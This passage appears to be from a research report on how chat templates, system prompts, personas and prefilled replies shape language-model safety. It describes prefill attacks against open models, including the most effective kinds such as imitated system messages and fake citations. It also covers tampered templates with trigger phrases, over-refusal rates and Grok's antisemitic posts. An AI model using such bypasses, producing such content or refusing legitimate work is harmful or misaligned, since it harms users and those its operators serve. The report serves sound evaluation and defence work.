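One short message also tests only a small part of a template. Finding the second Kimi fault required a conversation that included an earlier tool call and an empty message. A good test set would therefore include a system prompt, several turns, earlier tool calls and earlier reasoning. Even such a set would probably miss a tampered template, which produces the right tokens until someone uses its trigger phrase.

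Comparing the template's text avoids that weakness. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their SHA-256 hashes, short codes that change if even one character of the template does. If the hashes differ, the tool lists the lines that differ.

Templates often differ from the reference for innocent reasons, because operators add their own instructions and developers correct their own templates, so the reference has to be a particular version. A template that matches can still lead to the wrong tokens. vLLM could have had an exact copy of Kimi's template and still dropped the switch, and Ollama added its extra start token to text that was already formatted. Anyone who runs a model needs to check both the template's text and the tokens the model receives.

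Fogel and colleagues also suggest that platforms scan templates for patterns typical of tampering, but they concede that a careful attacker could disguise these patterns. A *provenance record*, a signed account of where a file came from and who built it, would help more with trust. Parts of the software industry already use such records, but GGUF files have none, so a person who finds a changed template can't verify who changed it. Many people treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

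Conformance tests check the model's behaviour instead of its input. OpenAI's test for gpt-oss helps hosts verify, among other things, that they handle tool calls correctly. Willison points out that a fixed list of expected answers wouldn't work, because models don't give identical replies even at temperature zero. Artificial Analysis therefore counts a host as equal to its reference when the host's result falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval.

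Moonshot's current test suite checks sampling settings, image input, long answers, tool calls and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each. Adding a few hundred harmful and harmless requests would increase the running time only slightly and would show whether a host's version of the model still refuses as the developer's does.

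## Default safety system prompts and the effect of leaving them out

A template can also add a system prompt that neither the operator nor the user sent. In 2023, Meta and Mistral AI each published a standard prompt meant to make their open models safer, and both later moved away from those prompts. Operators who want safety instructions in the system prompt now usually have to write their own.

### Llama 2's default prompt

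Meta's sample code for Llama 2 put a safety prompt before every conversation by default. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reproduces the text. The prompt describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, lists seven kinds of content to avoid, and calls for unbiased and positive answers. A second paragraph covers confused questions and false information. The prompt doesn't explain how to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on a similar subject. The prompt that Latif and colleagues used in training is more specific. It instructs the model to first decide whether a request is safe, then either refuse briefly or help.

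Meta's 2023 paper introducing the models, *Llama 2*, advised developers to run their own safety tests before deployment because Meta had tested only in English and could not cover every scenario. The paper also reported a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on Meta's helpfulness data. In the LessWrong discussion *llama we doing this again*, one reader called that rate absurdly low for a model that catches most unsafe requests, and another pointed out that it covered only the helpfulness data. Such data presumably contains few requests that look harmful, so the model could still refuse many borderline questions.

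After users complained about false refusals, Meta issued an update notice (copied on the Chinese platform OpenI) recommending that the safety prompt no longer be used by default. Meta gave overly broad instructions to be cautious as one example of what causes these refusals. It kept the prompt in its code as an optional example and advised developers to keep using safety classifiers.

Researchers continued to use the prompt. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) calls it the "legacy" prompt and tests attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat both with it and with an empty system prompt. An attack success rate for Llama 2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which of the two it used. Lyu and colleagues found that the prompt can also help developers who add it only after fine-tuning.

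### Mistral's optional prompt

Mistral AI left its safety prompt off by default. Its four short sentences ask the model to answer with care, respect and truth, and to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. API customers could add the prompt to a request with the safe_prompt setting, according to Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt*.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the model declined every harmful question in a test set when Mistral's system prompt was on. The prompt slightly reduced the quality of ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the model averaged 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with Llama 2's. The standard deviation over ten runs was at most 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

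The paper also compares the models' answers to a question about how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2 Chat 13B refused to answer, while Mistral 7B answered correctly. The models had different safety prompts, so the example cannot show whether the model or the prompt caused the refusal.

Mistral AI has since deprecated the safe_prompt setting. It now recommends Custom Guardrails, moderation rules that a developer declares in each API request (Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*). Developers can also call a separate classifier that sorts text into nine categories. Mistral AI was already using this classifier to moderate Le Chat, its consumer app, when it released the classifier (Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API*, 2024).

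In Mistral AI's internal tests, 10% to 20% of the texts its classifier flagged were harmless, depending on the category (precision of 0.8 to 0.9). The classifier missed 1% to 30% of harmful texts (recall of 0.7 to 0.99). Mistral AI suggests that developers with particular goals, such as fewer false alarms, use the raw scores and set their own thresholds, which a system prompt doesn't let them do.

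### What open models now receive by default

The default system prompts in Meta's later models mostly have nothing to do with safety. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin noticed that the Llama 3.1 template had begun to add a system message with the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. A researcher who sends no system prompt to such a model is therefore still testing it with a system message. Another user complained that the implicit text was causing "massive headaches".

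In *Update chat template*, pcuenq proposed a template for Llama 3.2 in vision mode that includes a system prompt only if the user supplies one. A member of Meta's team recommended not supplying one unless the model has tools. The standard system message in OpenAI's gpt-oss format isn't a safety prompt.

Two years after using a default system prompt to make its models more cautious, Meta suggested one for Llama 4 to make the model less cautious. *Suggested System Prompt*, a repost of Meta's text, presents it as a way to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The prompt describes a confident, friendly conversationalist who recognises when a person only wants to chat or vent.

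### The consumer app and the API

A model may receive a hidden system prompt even when an API caller sends none. Willison (2025) found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API even when he supplied a system prompt, so some hidden text must have contained it. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to reproduce part of that text, though perhaps not exactly. It included the date, a note that the model was accessed through an API, and a default verbosity of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. These instructions concern format, not safety. Willison objected that OpenAI had not documented the hidden prompt, since developers want to know everything the model reads.

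Consumer apps add far more. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, but API callers don't get them automatically. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 published, leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies and, for five Claude models, compared the published prompt with a leaked version.

| Average over five Claude models | Published prompt | Leaked prompt |
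|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools | 17.1% | 57.2% |

The averages work out to roughly 1,000 words about safety in the published prompts and 1,800 in the leaked ones, so the leaked prompts seem to contain more safety text, even though it makes up a smaller share of each prompt. API requests sent without a system prompt include none of this text.

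The percentages are rough because Patsakis and colleagues sorted paragraphs with a simple word-matching program that was right on 35 of 48 test paragraphs. Four of the leaked prompts contained between 76% and 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences, which suggests that these leaks are fairly accurate, but the fifth contained only 38%. The team analysed only the text of the prompts, so its results don't show how much the app's prompt changes the model's refusals.

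System prompts also vary by type of product. Patsakis and colleagues classed 152 of 155 chat-assistant prompts as mainly cautious or truth-seeking, and every coding-agent prompt as purely operational. An operator who follows this pattern when building a coding agent on an API would give the model detailed instructions about files and tools but few about harmful requests.

### Willingness to refuse and ability to tell requests apart

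A safety prompt can raise refusals of harmful requests by making the model better at distinguishing them from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more of everything. *MOSSBench* (2024) tested Gemini-Pro 1.5 on harmless questions about images that can look risky. The model refused 29.33% of them without a system prompt and 45.33% with a prompt about strict ethical guidelines. The test included no harmful questions, so it didn't measure whether the prompt also helped the model recognise harm.

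Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested both kinds of request and analysed the results with signal detection theory. Psychologists use this method to separate how well a person detects something from how readily the person reports it. Here, a harmful request is the signal and a refusal is the report. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

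$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. *Discriminability*, $d'$, is higher when the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests. The *response criterion*, $c$, is lower when the model refuses both kinds of request more readily.

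Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and a new system prompt raises these rates to 90% and 20%.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| New prompt | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |
| A better-discriminating model | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0.00 |

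The new prompt shifts only the criterion and leaves $d'$ the same, but a test with only harmful requests would make it look like an improvement. To discriminate better, the model would have to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, as in the last row.

### Eight kinds of prompt on thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answer directly, refuse harmful requests, ask about unclear ones, rely on evidence, follow the ranking of instructions, treat outside text as data, give safe partial help, or analyse harmful text without acting on it. Each family had three types of prompt: vague, explicit with concrete conditions, and explicit with an added fallback for uncertain cases. Each type had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. The requests came from HarmBench, XSTest (which pairs harmful requests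 with harmless ones that look similar) and IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions. The signal detection analysis used only HarmBench and XSTest.

The table gives partial eta-squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on $d'$ | Effect on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
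| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The model largely determined how well refusals separated harmful from harmless requests, and the prompt mainly changed how readily the model refused. Average $c$ was 0.553 under answer-first prompts and 0.302 under refuse-first prompts, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.36, about the average in the study, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81% and refusals of harmless requests from about 4% to 7%.

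More detailed prompts also made models more willing to refuse. Average $c$ fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Many of the fallbacks told the model to ask a question or give partial help, and one refuse-first prompt even warned against refusing harmless analysis. The prompt family had a small effect on $d'$, which averaged 2.46 for answer-first prompts and 2.25 for evidence-first ones, but the direction of the differences varied between models.

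The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests per prompt. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models were harmful, so the scores of these three models are too rough to rank them.

The analysis also counts only outright refusals. A model that declines a harmful request and offers a safe alternative is scored as not refusing, so a prompt that encourages partial help could lower $d'$ without making the model more dangerous. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies without seeing the requests. In a check of 105 replies from the three frontier models, it agreed with a human rater on 18 of 21 refusals but on only 5 of 27 cases of safe help.

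The study also included a condition without a system prompt, but Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded it from their main statistical tests because it had no clarity levels. Those tests therefore compare safety prompts with one another and don't directly measure the effect of omitting the prompt. Each prompt was only one to a few sentences long and had a single priority, so a consumer app's prompt of several thousand words may have a different effect.

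### Safety prompts for agents

These tests used single requests, but an agent often handles many tasks in one session, and its safety can depend on when a harmful request arrives. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models 400 harmful tasks in simulated settings such as a bank account or an email program. Each harmful task came either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the agent had carried out, or meant to carry out, anything harmful. All seven models were less safe when the harmful task came first, which Sun and colleagues call the *cold-start safety gap*.

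The test used two system prompts. The plain one describes a helpful assistant with tools, and the other adds two sentences about putting user safety first and politely refusing requests that seem harmful. The table shows the share of harmful tasks on which the agent acted safely.

| Model | Start, plain prompt | Start, safety prompt | After 20 tasks, plain prompt | After 20 tasks, safety prompt |
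|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 14.8% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 94.8% |

The safety prompt raised the rate in every model, both at the start of a session and after 20 tasks. In Llama-3.3-70B, it raised the rate at the start from 23.6% to 60.6%, but the rate with the same prompt was 87.9% after 20 tasks. With the prompt, the gap between the start and after 20 tasks closed only in Qwen3.5-9B. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and that safety instructions can't substitute for a history of ordinary tasks.

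The safety prompt narrowed the gap in safety between the start of a session and after ordinary tasks in six of the seven models. With the safety prompt, five of them started a session within four points of the level they reached after 20 ordinary tasks under the plain prompt, and Qwen3.5-9B started above that level. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which was still very unsafe at the start with the safety prompt (14.8%) but reached 80.4% after a single ordinary task.

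Sun and colleagues suggest that earlier tasks activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more careful. To find out which part of the history matters, they kept the users' ordinary requests and replaced the agent's replies with agreeable, random or empty text. Safety still improved in every model. Replacing the requests while keeping the real replies usually improved safety less. These results show that the requests matter but don't test the persona explanation directly.

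They recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users arrive and keeping those tasks in its history. When the history contained the agent's real replies, average accuracy on two tool-use benchmarks was almost unchanged after 20 tasks. Replacing those replies with short agreeable sentences lowered accuracy more. After 20 tasks with these canned replies, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one of the benchmarks fell from 78% to 50%.

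For the safety prompt, Sun and colleagues reported only how often agents behaved safely on harmful tasks. If safety prompts affect agents as they did the models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, part of the gain would come from agents refusing more tasks in general, including legitimate ones. An operator could check this by running the same agent on ordinary tasks with and without the two added sentences.

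## Personas and instructions set by operators

Most operators write a system prompt to build a product, and safety is only part of that work. A *persona* is the name, character or role that the system prompt assigns to the model. A bank might give its assistant a name and a list of services, and a game studio might give its assistant a character. Users can also ask a model to play a role, and they have often done so to jailbreak it. An operator's persona has more authority than a user's request, is in place before the first message, and is normally hidden from the user. Operators usually choose personas for commercial reasons, but a persona can still change what a model treats as dangerous.

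### What operators may change

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority. The operator's system prompt counts as a developer message, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | Can an operator override them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
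| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | No | Not reproducing a whole copyrighted book |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | No | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | Operators, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Yes | A tutor that gives hints and withholds the solution |
| User | Users, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Yes, explicitly | Truthfulness and objectivity |
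| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults | Yes, even by implication | Avoiding swear words |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer message tells the model to tutor a pupil without giving away the answer. When the pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. In another, the developer message describes a library assistant that can print any book in full, but the model should refuse to do so.

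The last two rows of the table matter most for personas. Tone is a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. OpenAI wants defaults such as truthfulness to change only on explicit instruction, so that a change in style never alters the model's factual stance as a side effect. The model should also resist messages that try to weaken higher-level rules by confusing it into another persona.

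The limits are looser on the API than in OpenAI's own products. In ChatGPT, OpenAI promises that customization won't override anything above the guideline level, apart from legal compliance. It only encourages API developers to follow the same principle, so an operator could explicitly ask for a one-sided assistant. But under the early-2025 version of the Model Spec, operators could not present a model as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Operators who break OpenAI's policies can lose API access. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently in August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the five levels.

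Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets similar limits. Operators may give Claude another name and personality, restrict it to certain tasks, or turn on some behaviours that are off by default. They can't remove its absolute prohibitions or use a persona to make it abandon its principles. Some protections for users apply whatever the operator writes. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic's usage policy adds duties for the operator, such as having a professional review certain high-risk advice before it reaches consumers. A model can't check that such a review takes place, so this kind of rule depends on Anthropic enforcing it.

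These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, which usually describes the behaviour it intends up to three months ahead.

### Why a persona affects more than tone

The rules treat tone and judgement as separate things that an operator can change independently. The model has no such separation. If $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $y$ a reply of $n$ tokens, the probability of the reply is

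$$\pi(y \mid s, u) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid s, u, y_{<k})$$

Every token a model generates depends on the system prompt, so the prompt can shift the probability of any of them, including the first words, which often determine whether the model refuses. The model has learned from its training text how different kinds of people write and what they tend to do. If the prompt describes a brisk assistant who hates delays, short sentences become more likely, and quick approvals may too. Developers train models to rank higher-level rules above such cues, but this learned tendency can fail.

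In an early study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT personas, including historical figures such as Muhammad Ali, and scored more than half a million replies for toxicity. Depending on the persona, toxicity rose up to sixfold. The replies also targeted some groups, such as certain races, about three times as much as others, regardless of persona. OpenAI has since replaced that model many times. The study measured offensive language, which a persona can change without making the model more willing to help with something dangerous.

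### Six prompts for an email agent

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on a judgement that the persona doesn't mention. Acting as agents, the models decided, without a person checking, whether to follow the links in an email or block it. The test set had 1,000 phishing emails (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) and 1,000 legitimate ones. The phishing emails contained real malicious links, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a version of one of the tested models, wrote their text.

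Six of the prompts ranged from cautious to permissive. The table shows the averages over all 11 models.

| Prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trusting of context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Task instruction only | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The efficiency-first prompt, which a company could plausibly write, describes an executive assistant whose main concern is avoiding delays. Agents with this prompt let through more phishing than agents with only the task instruction, but they also blocked slightly more legitimate email, so the prompt did more than make them less cautious. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, by contrast, system prompts mostly changed how readily models refused.

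Individual models varied much more than the averages did. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, let through under 1% of the phishing emails with one of these prompts and 97% with another. Averaged over the six prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked about 97% of phishing but also 70% of legitimate email, and GPT-5.2 blocked about 95% of phishing but also 52% of legitimate email. An operator who chose a model by its phishing score alone could end up with an agent that blocks most of the customer's legitimate email.

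### Separating the system prompt from the question

Litvak attributes the differences in the table to the persona in the system prompt. But the six strategies also differed in the wording of the request sent with each email, so the table can't show how much each contributed. To separate them, Litvak ran a second experiment on two Gemini models, combining a neutral or security-oriented system prompt with a neutral or security-oriented user prompt. The table gives *recall*, the share of phishing emails that the agent blocked.

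| Which prompt was security-oriented | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| Only the user prompt | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Only the system prompt | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |

The *main effect* of the system prompt is the average recall with the security version minus the average with the neutral version. For Gemini 3 Flash,

$$\frac{98.5 + 85.7}{2} - \frac{52.8 + 67.4}{2} = 92.1 - 60.1 = 32.0 \text{ points}$$

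The same calculation for the user prompt gives

$$\frac{67.4 + 85.7}{2} - \frac{52.8 + 98.5}{2} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

Litvak concludes that the system prompt had about 36 times the effect of the user prompt. That ratio is misleading, because the 0.9 is the average of two large effects in opposite directions. The security-oriented user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt was neutral and lowered it by 12.8 points when the system prompt was already about security. The *interaction* is the difference between these two effects:

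$$(85.7 - 98.5) - (67.4 - 52.8) = -12.8 - 14.6 = -27.4 \text{ points}$$

A negative interaction means that the two prompts together achieved less than the sum of their separate effects. Part of this shortfall was unavoidable because recall can't exceed 100%. Adding both effects to the starting point would give 52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1%, so the interaction had to be at least 13.1 points below zero. This limit doesn't explain why the second security instruction made Gemini 3 Flash worse, and the experiment didn't test the cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with a main effect of 37.4 points for the system prompt, 10.6 for the user prompt and an interaction of −30.7.

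The operator's system prompt made a large difference under either user prompt, 45.7 points with the neutral one and 18.3 with the security-oriented one. The results don't show that the agent became better at recognising phishing, because the comparison doesn't report false alarms. Litvak then combined the security-oriented system prompt with a more balanced request, which blocked about 80% of phishing and 9% of legitimate email on the Gemini models. This is more useful to an operator than 98.5% with an unknown number of false alarms.

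Recall here measures how often the agent recognises that a third party is trying to deceive its user. The experiment is good evidence that system prompts can shift a model's safety judgements, but because nobody asks the agent for anything harmful, it is only indirect evidence about how often a model with a given persona would help someone do harm.

### A specific rule in place of a character

An operator can also tell the model exactly what to check instead of giving it a personality. One of Litvak's prompts told agents to compare the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the domain of the links in the email. GPT-4o-mini blocked an average of 32.8% of phishing emails with the six earlier prompts. With this one, it blocked 93.7% of phishing emails and 3.8% of legitimate ones.

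An attacker can satisfy this rule by registering one domain and using it for both the address and the link. On 73 such emails, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell to 30.1%. On average, the models caught 43.1% of these emails with the rule and 81.2% with only the task instruction. Of the 281 approvals that included an explanation, 65% cited the matching domains. The rule evidently led many models to overlook signs they would otherwise have noticed.

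The rule's low false alarm rate was also partly due to the test set, in which 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. Emails from real companies often link to other services, such as shared documents or meeting tools. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of 100 additional legitimate emails with mismatched domains.

Litvak argues that specific rules can also harm models that already detect phishing well, citing a drop in Claude Haiku 4.5's recall from 94.6% to 75.4% under one set of instructions. The loss is smaller than it appears, because Haiku had reached the higher figure by blocking 81.2% of legitimate email as well. Haiku was a far better agent with the best of the specific prompts, blocking 90.9% of phishing and 7.1% of legitimate email.

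A final prompt kept the domain rule but allowed the agent to block an email if something else looked suspicious. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the matching-domain emails and wrongly blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones. Under the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly blocked 67.6% of legitimate emails, because once it had that permission it treated almost everything as suspicious. An operator who replaces the model but keeps the system prompt can therefore get a very different product, and needs to repeat the tests.

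### Changes to live products

AI companies act as operators of their own consumer apps, and they can change the instructions without retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in ChatGPT more conversational through what it called a system prompt update. A February update to the same model's tone applied to both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's notes on the two updates don't mention refusals, so outsiders can't tell from them whether either update affected refusals.

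The best-known failure after a change of instructions involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR and other outlets reported. xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to the code that prepared the bot's input and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours and had restored outdated instructions.

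After experimenting with the wording, xAI identified three instructions as responsible. They told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce hateful views already in a thread and to set aside its core values to engage users.

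None of the three instructions that xAI blamed asked for hate speech. Two concerned style, and matching the tone of an extremist thread made extremist content more likely, as one would expect if a system prompt affects the whole reply. The evidence is limited because xAI had an interest in blaming the instructions and published no results from its experiments. Press coverage had pointed to another line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added that line days earlier and removed it on 8 July. Users were also provoking the bot, so the instructions alone probably don't explain everything it wrote.

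### What operators' prompts contain

Patsakis and colleagues studied a collection that gives some idea of what companies put in their system prompts. They used a word-matching program to assign each paragraph a single purpose.

| Purpose | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
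| Legal matters | 2.1% |
| Defence against instructions hidden in outside text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The strictest language follows the same pattern. Of 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about tool use, 478 about editing files and code, 111 about identity, and only 56 about harmful content. Fifteen prompts contained both safety rules and language about unrestricted content. These passages need not conflict, since they may apply to different situations.

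Personas can matter despite their small share of the text. Litvak's example of a security persona is two sentences long, and prompts of this kind changed recall by tens of points. The program also undercounts personas, because it counts each paragraph only towards its main purpose, even if the paragraph both describes a character and lists its tools.

The collection is a poor sample of operators in general. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 210 of the 407 prompts, so much of it consists of AI developers' instructions to their own products. Ordinary businesses that build on an API probably write shorter prompts and may give more space to the persona.

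Most of the texts are also of uncertain origin. Only 31 came from an official source, Anthropic's release notes, while outsiders extracted or reconstructed the other 376. An average of 1,319 words were added or deleted between successive versions of the published Claude Sonnet prompts. In a series of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, the average was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the larger figure to instability in the leaks, so differences between two leaked prompts are weak evidence that a company changed its instructions.

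## Prefilled assistant turns

An operator's system prompt affects which words a reply is likely to begin with. A caller who uses a prefill writes those first words, and the model generates the rest. On most open-weight models and some hosted ones, this is enough to get harmful answers to requests the model would otherwise refuse.

### How a prefill gets past refusal training

Normally, a model draws the first token of its reply from the probabilities it computes after reading the request $x$. If the caller supplies the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat y_{1:k}$, the first token that the model draws is

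$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{1:k})$$

A prefill replaces the opening of the model's reply, which is the part that refusal training changes most when safety alignment is shallow. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request by agreeing once in 1,000 attempts, and goes on to give a harmful answer in 60% of those cases. A request without a prefill then succeeds 6 times in 10,000 (0.001 × 0.6). If the caller prefills the agreement, the request succeeds 60% of the time. Further training that only made the agreement rarer would leave that 60% unchanged.

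*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that the model's internal state marked a request as harmful just as strongly under a prefill as when the model refused, so the prefill did not work by disguising the request. Blocking attention from the start of the reply to the prefill raised refusals by 21 points, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did not. A base model without safety training depended on the prefill in the same way. The prefill therefore seems to work through ordinary text continuation, without switching off any special safety mechanism.

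This fits the earlier finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. It also means a monitor could still detect the harm from the model's internal state at the request, which later tokens can't change. A provider could use such a monitor, but someone running the weights locally can leave it out.

The same mechanism explains the ordinary uses of prefilling in Anthropic's guide. After an opening brace, the model is very likely to continue with a JSON object, just as it is less likely to refuse after a prefilled agreement.

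### Twenty-three kinds of prefill on fifty open models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six providers. They used the 179 unambiguously harmful requests in ClearHarm, a dataset that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their 23 kinds of prefill ranged from simple agreement to invented citations and imitated system messages. For each request, they prepared five versions of each kind, most of them written by a copy of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed. This gave 115 prefills per request and 20,585 replies per model.

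Two safety classifiers scored each reply without seeing the prefill. A reply counted as a success only if both judged it harmful, and one of them also had to rate its help as strong and actionable, at least 4 out of 5. Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if version $v$ of kind $a$ succeeded on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the two main metrics are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v) \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_{v} S(r,a,v)$$

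The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked, so it describes someone who tries all of them. The best-strategy rate describes someone who uses only one kind of prefill and tries its five versions on each request.

Under both metrics the attacker gets several attempts, which inflates the scores. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in five attempts and 90% in 115. The team therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and scored the replies in the same way. The table compares the two conditions for the larger recent models.

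| Model | Five plain attempts | Best kind of prefill | 115 plain attempts | Any prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 88.3% | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
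| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning kept | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking provides the clearest evidence. On more than 90% of the requests, it resisted all 115 attempts without a prefill, yet a single kind of prefill succeeded on 91.6%. The any-strategy rate of 99.4% for DeepSeek-R1 is much weaker evidence, because repeating the requests without a prefill already reached 83.2%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which trains models to resist prefills, subtracts the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one. The same subtraction in the last two columns gives about 91 percentage points for Kimi and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

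The Llama baselines look surprisingly high. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful, useful answers to 57.5% of the requests within five plain attempts, while Jiang and colleagues got no such answers from it on AdvBench when they used its own chat template. Repeated attempts and different requests may explain part of the gap, but the paper with the higher figure doesn't discuss it.

Success depended heavily on the kind of prefill. Averaged over six models, imitated system messages succeeded on 73.7% of requests, fake citations on 67.5%, and the beginning of a set of instructions on 67.3%. A generic agreement succeeded on only 19.6%, and an agreement that named the topic of the request on 47.1%. Prefills that garbled the text usually failed. A safety test that tried only a generic agreement would make most of these models look far more robust than they are.

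Struppek and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would take sensitive expertise. Most of the requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so the rates may differ for harder technical requests. The team also didn't vary prefill length systematically. *J-Anchor* (2026), which describes a defence, distinguishes short openings from deep prefills that contain several sentences or part of an answer.

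### Larger models

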